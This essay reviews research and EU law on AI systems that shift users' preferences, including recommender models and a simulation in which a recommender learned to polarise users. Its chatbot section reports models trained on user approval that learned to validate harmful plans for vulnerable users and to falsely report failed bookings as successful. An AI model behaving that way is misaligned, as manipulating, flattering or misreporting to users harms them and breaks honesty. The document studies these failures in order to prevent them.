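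Scoring an AI by people's initial preferences can even drive people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life once he had it, but an assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy.

Scoring outcomes by final preferences constrains the system least. Bob the believer looks back on the first exposure and scores it at +100, which removes the initial penalty. Influence now earns 100*H*, compared with 10*H* for inaction, so it is the better choice from the first step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, their judgement already reflects that.

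One of their examples comes close to the 2022 paper's claim that behaviour shapes preference. A person and a robot cook together in a video game, where each soup takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. Each delivery moves the person halfway towards caring only about the item she delivered. Someone who loves delivering onions can enjoy three deliveries per soup, while someone who loves delivering plates can enjoy only one. A robot that maximises her current satisfaction therefore has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions, which would change her tastes without any argument. If the robot were instead scored by her initial love of plates, it would have a reason to keep her away from onions altogether.

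Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including rules that limit influence, and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or leave the system doing almost nothing.

Designers could limit how far ahead the system plans. If Bob's current preferences supply the score, a recommender that looks only two steps ahead doesn't change them. A short horizon also rules out schemes that take many steps to carry out, but it makes the system ignore later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might let a system discover how to make its users addicted, so no single length is safe against both problems.

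### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a program to see whether it would learn, by trial and error, a strategy like the one calculated for Bob's hypothetical recommender. In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. It has access to how often it has recommended each source and how often the user has clicked, but not to the user's click probabilities. One of the five simulated users, labelled "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources.

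Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that showing left-wing users a right-wing article tends to make them more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the opposite direction, and the centrist's likelihood of clicking doesn't change.

The program learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist mostly centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with politically extreme users it had not been trained on.

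A rough calculation shows why showing right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose that seven of them are enough to raise the strong left-winger's click rate to the 75% ceiling. Showing them in place of left-wing articles loses about two clicks, and the higher click rate then gains about five over the last 15 recommendations. But a simpler program, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Some of its random choices would have polarised users too, though far less systematically. So repeated training runs kept producing a strategy of systematic polarisation, even though a recommender in this simulation could have done about as well without one.

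Kasirzadeh and Evans built the users to be polarisable, so the experiment shows that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit this weakness, but not that real users have it. They based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but describe their version as greatly simplified. The Facebook and Instagram trial, by contrast, found no measurable change in users' political attitudes.

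### Training chatbots on thumbs-up

Language models can learn which users are easy to manipulate. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a conference talk by Carroll (2024), describes training a safety-trained model further to get thumbs-up from users played by other language models. Some of the simulated users who came for therapy rewarded any validation, even of harmful plans, while the rest rewarded responsible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded any validation, the model learned to identify them by their character traits and encourage them in harmful behaviour. It treated the other 98% much as it had before the training.

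The researchers then used another model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm somewhat in therapy conversations, but only a little in booking conversations. Before this filtering, the booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Afterwards, it told a user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested starting with a shorter film.

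Only the festival case resembles preference change, because the assistant avoids a task it might fail by making the user less keen on it. The false booking deceives users about a fact, and the therapy model exploits a craving for approval that its users already had. The simulated users were following a script, so the study cannot show how real people would change.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues fills part of that gap because it found that a sycophantic chatbot slightly weakened real people's preference for advice from friends and family. But the researchers chose the chatbot's sycophantic manner themselves, so no single experiment here tests the whole process, from a person's feedback through training to a change in that same person.

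### Does this make alignment "futile"?

The models support one important point in the 2022 paper, that better measurement would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the recommender has exact information about what Bob wants now and what he would want as a believer. The recommender uses this information to make him a believer. Improving its model of Bob without changing its objective would only make it do this more reliably.

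The models also show that this happens only when the system has some means of changing the person, the change raises the score overall, and the system can learn or plan how to bring it about. The kidney study shows that it isn't enough for preferences to change over time. So "futile" fits only systems that maximise the satisfaction of preferences they can alter, with no further rule about which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single best objective exists, but they are cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of which preferences should count still manage to help friends whose preferences change.

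## Telling acceptable preference change from manipulation

Learning to appreciate jazz and becoming addicted to gambling both change what a person likes, but hardly anyone objects to the first. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They don't formally define the boundaries, but they name two kinds of preference that bear on where to draw them. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about the process that forms or alters one's preferences. These suggest two tests, and the invented cases below cover every combination of passing and failing them.

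| What happens | Does the person want the new preference? | Does the person accept how it came about? |
|---|---|---|
| A man who wishes he liked mushrooms asks a recipe app for help, and its milder dishes win him over. | Yes | Yes |
| A woman who wants to enjoy running comes to enjoy it because her fitness app invents admiring messages from strangers. | Yes | No |
| A man takes an honest online wine course and can no longer enjoy the cheap wine he used to love. | No | Yes |
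| A video app times its notifications to catch a commuter when he is bored, and he ends up craving gambling videos that he wishes he didn't like. | No | No |

The recipe app's influence is acceptable and the video app's is manipulation. The runner is glad she has her new taste, but Franklin and colleagues hold that the ends do not always justify the means, which counts against the fitness app. Nobody manipulated the wine drinker, yet he has a taste he would rather not have. A company would have to inspect its methods to find the problem in the runner's case, and ask users whether they are happy with their new tastes to find the problem in the wine drinker's.

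### Which methods are acceptable?

Franklin and colleagues draw on philosophy and behavioural science for standards to judge methods of influence. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler contrasts nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, with "sludge", which serves whoever designed it. Sludge discourages people from acting in their own interest or encourages self-defeating behaviour, often by adding friction, as when a company makes a subscription tedious to cancel. Sunstein proposes audits to find and remove it. Sunstein and Thaler's libertarian paternalism permits influence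 that helps people pursue their existing goals without changing those goals or using coercion or material incentives.

These standards can conflict. A gambler may understand exactly how an app hooked him, so hidden causes alone don't explain why Franklin and colleagues class induced addiction as unacceptable. Sunstein's standard explains this better, because the app worked without engaging the gambler's judgement. In a September 2022 follow-up on recommender systems, Ashton and Franklin also reject the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

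A bigger gap in the argument is that Franklin and colleagues treat this guidance as a set of preference-change preferences, although it records what scholars recommend, not what any particular person accepts. One smoker might be delighted to be tricked into quitting, while another might resent even a gentle nudge. A test based on what the person accepts requires asking her, and one based on what she ought to accept requires a moral argument, even if the answer is called a preference.

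### Asking the user first

Ashton and Franklin would ask people how they feel about their own preferences, because clicks cannot distinguish a film that a viewer simply enjoys from a guilty pleasure, which she enjoys but wishes she didn't. She may not want to lose even a guilty pleasure, so Ashton and Franklin also distinguish disliking a present preference from wanting a different one in future. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a recommender that respected only his current taste would keep him disliking them.

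Franklin et al.'s main proposal is preference-change consent. Before displaying an item, a recommender would show the user how the item was likely to change her preferences and prompt her to say whether she was comfortable with that. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show her what it had inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether it was right.

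The second idea is easy to build. Consent is much harder, because the recommender would need to predict how each item would affect each user, and experiments so far have measured at best the average effects of whole feeds or weeks of conversation. A single folk song also changes very little, so a listener could reasonably agree to every song and still object to what six months of them had done to her taste. It would make more sense to ask her about the direction of the feed than about each item.

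### Can meta-preferences carry the weight?

The obvious way around a rule based on meta-preferences is to change the meta-preferences. If the video app persuades the commuter that gambling is a respectable hobby, he will stop wishing that he didn't like it, and his craving will satisfy the rule. Ashton and Franklin concede this but reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences: walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what somebody wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas changing that wish may take something like a chronic illness. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

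That reply is plausible, but it rests on philosophical work and examples rather than measurement. The Swedish clipboard experiment is a reason for caution, since most participants accepted at least one reversed moral statement as their own. This suggests that people's reports of their deeper commitments aren't fixed either, although the experiment didn't measure meta-preferences.

A meta-preference may also be weak. Suppose a man loves football but has a slight wish that he preferred opera. An assistant that filled his evenings with opera would satisfy the slight wish at the expense of the strong preference. Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference, and that one must balance the two. That is sensible, but they give no way to compare how strong each one is.

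Many people will have no view on whether they want to become fond of folk music. If asked in a questionnaire, they may make up an answer on the spot. Meta-preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants to be both more ambitious and more content. Franklin and colleagues note that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and describe this as a third-order preference. But a wish for consistency doesn't determine whether ambition or contentment should take priority.

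A common way to settle such conflicts is to appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what the person would want after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are excited or moved, so favouring what they want when calm already takes a side. The paper also cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones.

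I think this objection succeeds, but it also hurts their own position.

 

If there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge a person's meta-preferences, we cannot show that a system has corrupted them. A partial remedy is to record, before people start using a system, what they want to become, and to compare that with what they say later. The comparison would reveal any change, but not whether they had been misled or had grown wiser.

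### Rules that limit influence

Other researchers have tried to write limits on influence into the system's objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender for moving people away from where their preferences would have gone without it. Ideally, they would compare each user with a version of that user who could see all the content and choose freely. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substitute one who gets random recommendations, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

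Each item's total is the sum of three scores: how much the user likes it now, how much she would have liked it at the start, and how much she would have liked it after the natural shifts. Suppose a listener now values a folk song at 0.8, but would have valued it at 0.2 in January and at 0.3 after months of random songs. Its total is 1.3. A song that scores 0.6 on all three has a total of 1.8, so the recommender does better by playing that one.

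In a simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement but −1.09 by the users' natural preferences. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 and 4.57. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, although it is about 30%. The gain by natural preferences was partly to be expected, because they trained the recommender on that measure and chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past records, without direct access to their preferences.

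To apply this rule, a company must estimate how each user's preferences change over time and how they would have changed under random recommendations. It must also assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, so it again faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make. Ashton and Franklin also object that the rule ignores whether users welcome the change. The man might never have come to like mushrooms if the app had shown him random recipes, so the rule would penalise the app for helping him.

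In their 2024 work on Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits helpful influence. A policy π passes only if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable θ.

As before, θ is a cognitive state, and EU<sub>θ</sub> is the total score the person would expect to give the policy from that state. Every version of her that the system could bring about must like the policy at least as much as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making it worse for another. The rule is attractive because each version judges policies only on its own scale, so nobody has to weigh the original Bob's displeasure against the believer's pleasure.

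The drawback is that any version of a person can veto an action. The original Bob prefers inaction to conspiracy content, so the recommender can't show it to him. But the example of the tired woman on the couch uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the rule also stops the fitness app from getting her moving. Inaction always satisfies the rule, and in both examples it is the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

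This rule requires a list of all the people a user might become, with each one's opinion of every policy. It also requires a definition of inaction, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a meta-preference, because its reward functions score events and not changes from one set of preferences to another. Citing the 2022 paper, they suggest scoring those changes too. That could distinguish the two examples if the woman wants to become someone who enjoys exercise and Bob does not want to become a believer.

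Kanwal and Tran credit Franklin and colleagues' 2022 paper with introducing meta-preferences, which in that paper belong to the person whom the system affects. They instead use the word for limits on how a system may change people, and they propose five such limits as one possible set.

Their coherence limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Designers would have to estimate what the person should do according to each of these, and how far the answers differ. Another limit, later endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back from the end of the period. Checking this means asking her or predicting her answer. The test shares the weakness of any score based on final preferences, since Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion.

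A limit on the size of change might catch Bob's case. It caps how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline, both in total and at any one step. Designers must choose the baseline, which for an educational program might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. The formula as written compares averages, so if a policy were equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, the two shifts could cancel out and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

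Under the remaining limits, a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The limit on errors protects Bob most directly, provided someone can establish that the conspiracy theories are false. Kanwal and Tran have not tested any of the five limits, and they do not specify the tolerances or most of the measurements. They also concede that limiting change can protect preferences that reflect addiction or discrimination.

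### Are preferences the right target?

Franklin and Ashton later co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which questions the goal of satisfying preferences at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters. Some values may have no common scale, in which case a single reward number misrepresents them. The standard theory of rational choice describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable.

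They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A tool with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

This helps with some of the cases above. A teacher's job includes changing what pupils enjoy, but a pharmacist should not encourage customers to like sedatives. The role could therefore provide the baseline that Kanwal and Tran leave unspecified. It would also be harder for a system to change a publicly agreed standard by influencing one user than to change that user's own preferences.

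But new products often have no settled role. A company that sells an AI companion, the person who uses it and that person's family may disagree about whether a good companion should encourage its user to go out more. AI may also have already influenced the views of the people who negotiate the standard. Even with an agreed standard, there would still need to be a way to detect when a system had broken it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

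### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act is an attempt to set such a standard by law. The draft that Franklin and his colleagues discussed in 2022 banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. It also banned systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

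In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) considered this too narrow. They wanted the law to draw on behavioural science and research on preference change, to recognise psychological differences that a system could exploit, and to count harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. A guest post on the OECD's website, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, makes the same case and also calls for sludge audits and regulation of experiments that alter people's behaviour without informed consent.

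In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, but its text still referred only to distorted behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, asked legislators to prohibit deliberately distorting preferences as well. They warned of a loophole, because a system could change someone's preferences long before any harmful behaviour followed. For example, an app might give a man a taste for gambling years before he places his first bet.

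The adopted Article 5 partly addressed this. It covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it can apply even if nobody intended the effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But the technique must still materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

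Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban on subliminal techniques covers those that influence how people form values and opinions, as well as those that influence decisions. The ban's other conditions still apply, so a changed preference can be part of a violation but is not one in itself. The fitness app deceives the runner but would probably escape the ban because it does her no significant harm. The video app would be more likely to fall under the ban if the commuter's craving led him to gamble away his savings.

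The guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, but do not treat lost time or lost autonomy as separate categories. The Parliament's 2023 text protected people from systems that exploit their personality traits, but the adopted rule on vulnerable people covers only age, disability and social or economic situation. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, which could cover some sludge.

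Slow changes are particularly difficult to deal with. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the Act covers harms that build up over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent such harms when they come from prolonged conversations with chatbots, which might reinforce someone's low mood for months or years.

*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and that each case needs its own assessment. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum series describes supervision as highly fragmented, so companies may face different authorities in different member states.
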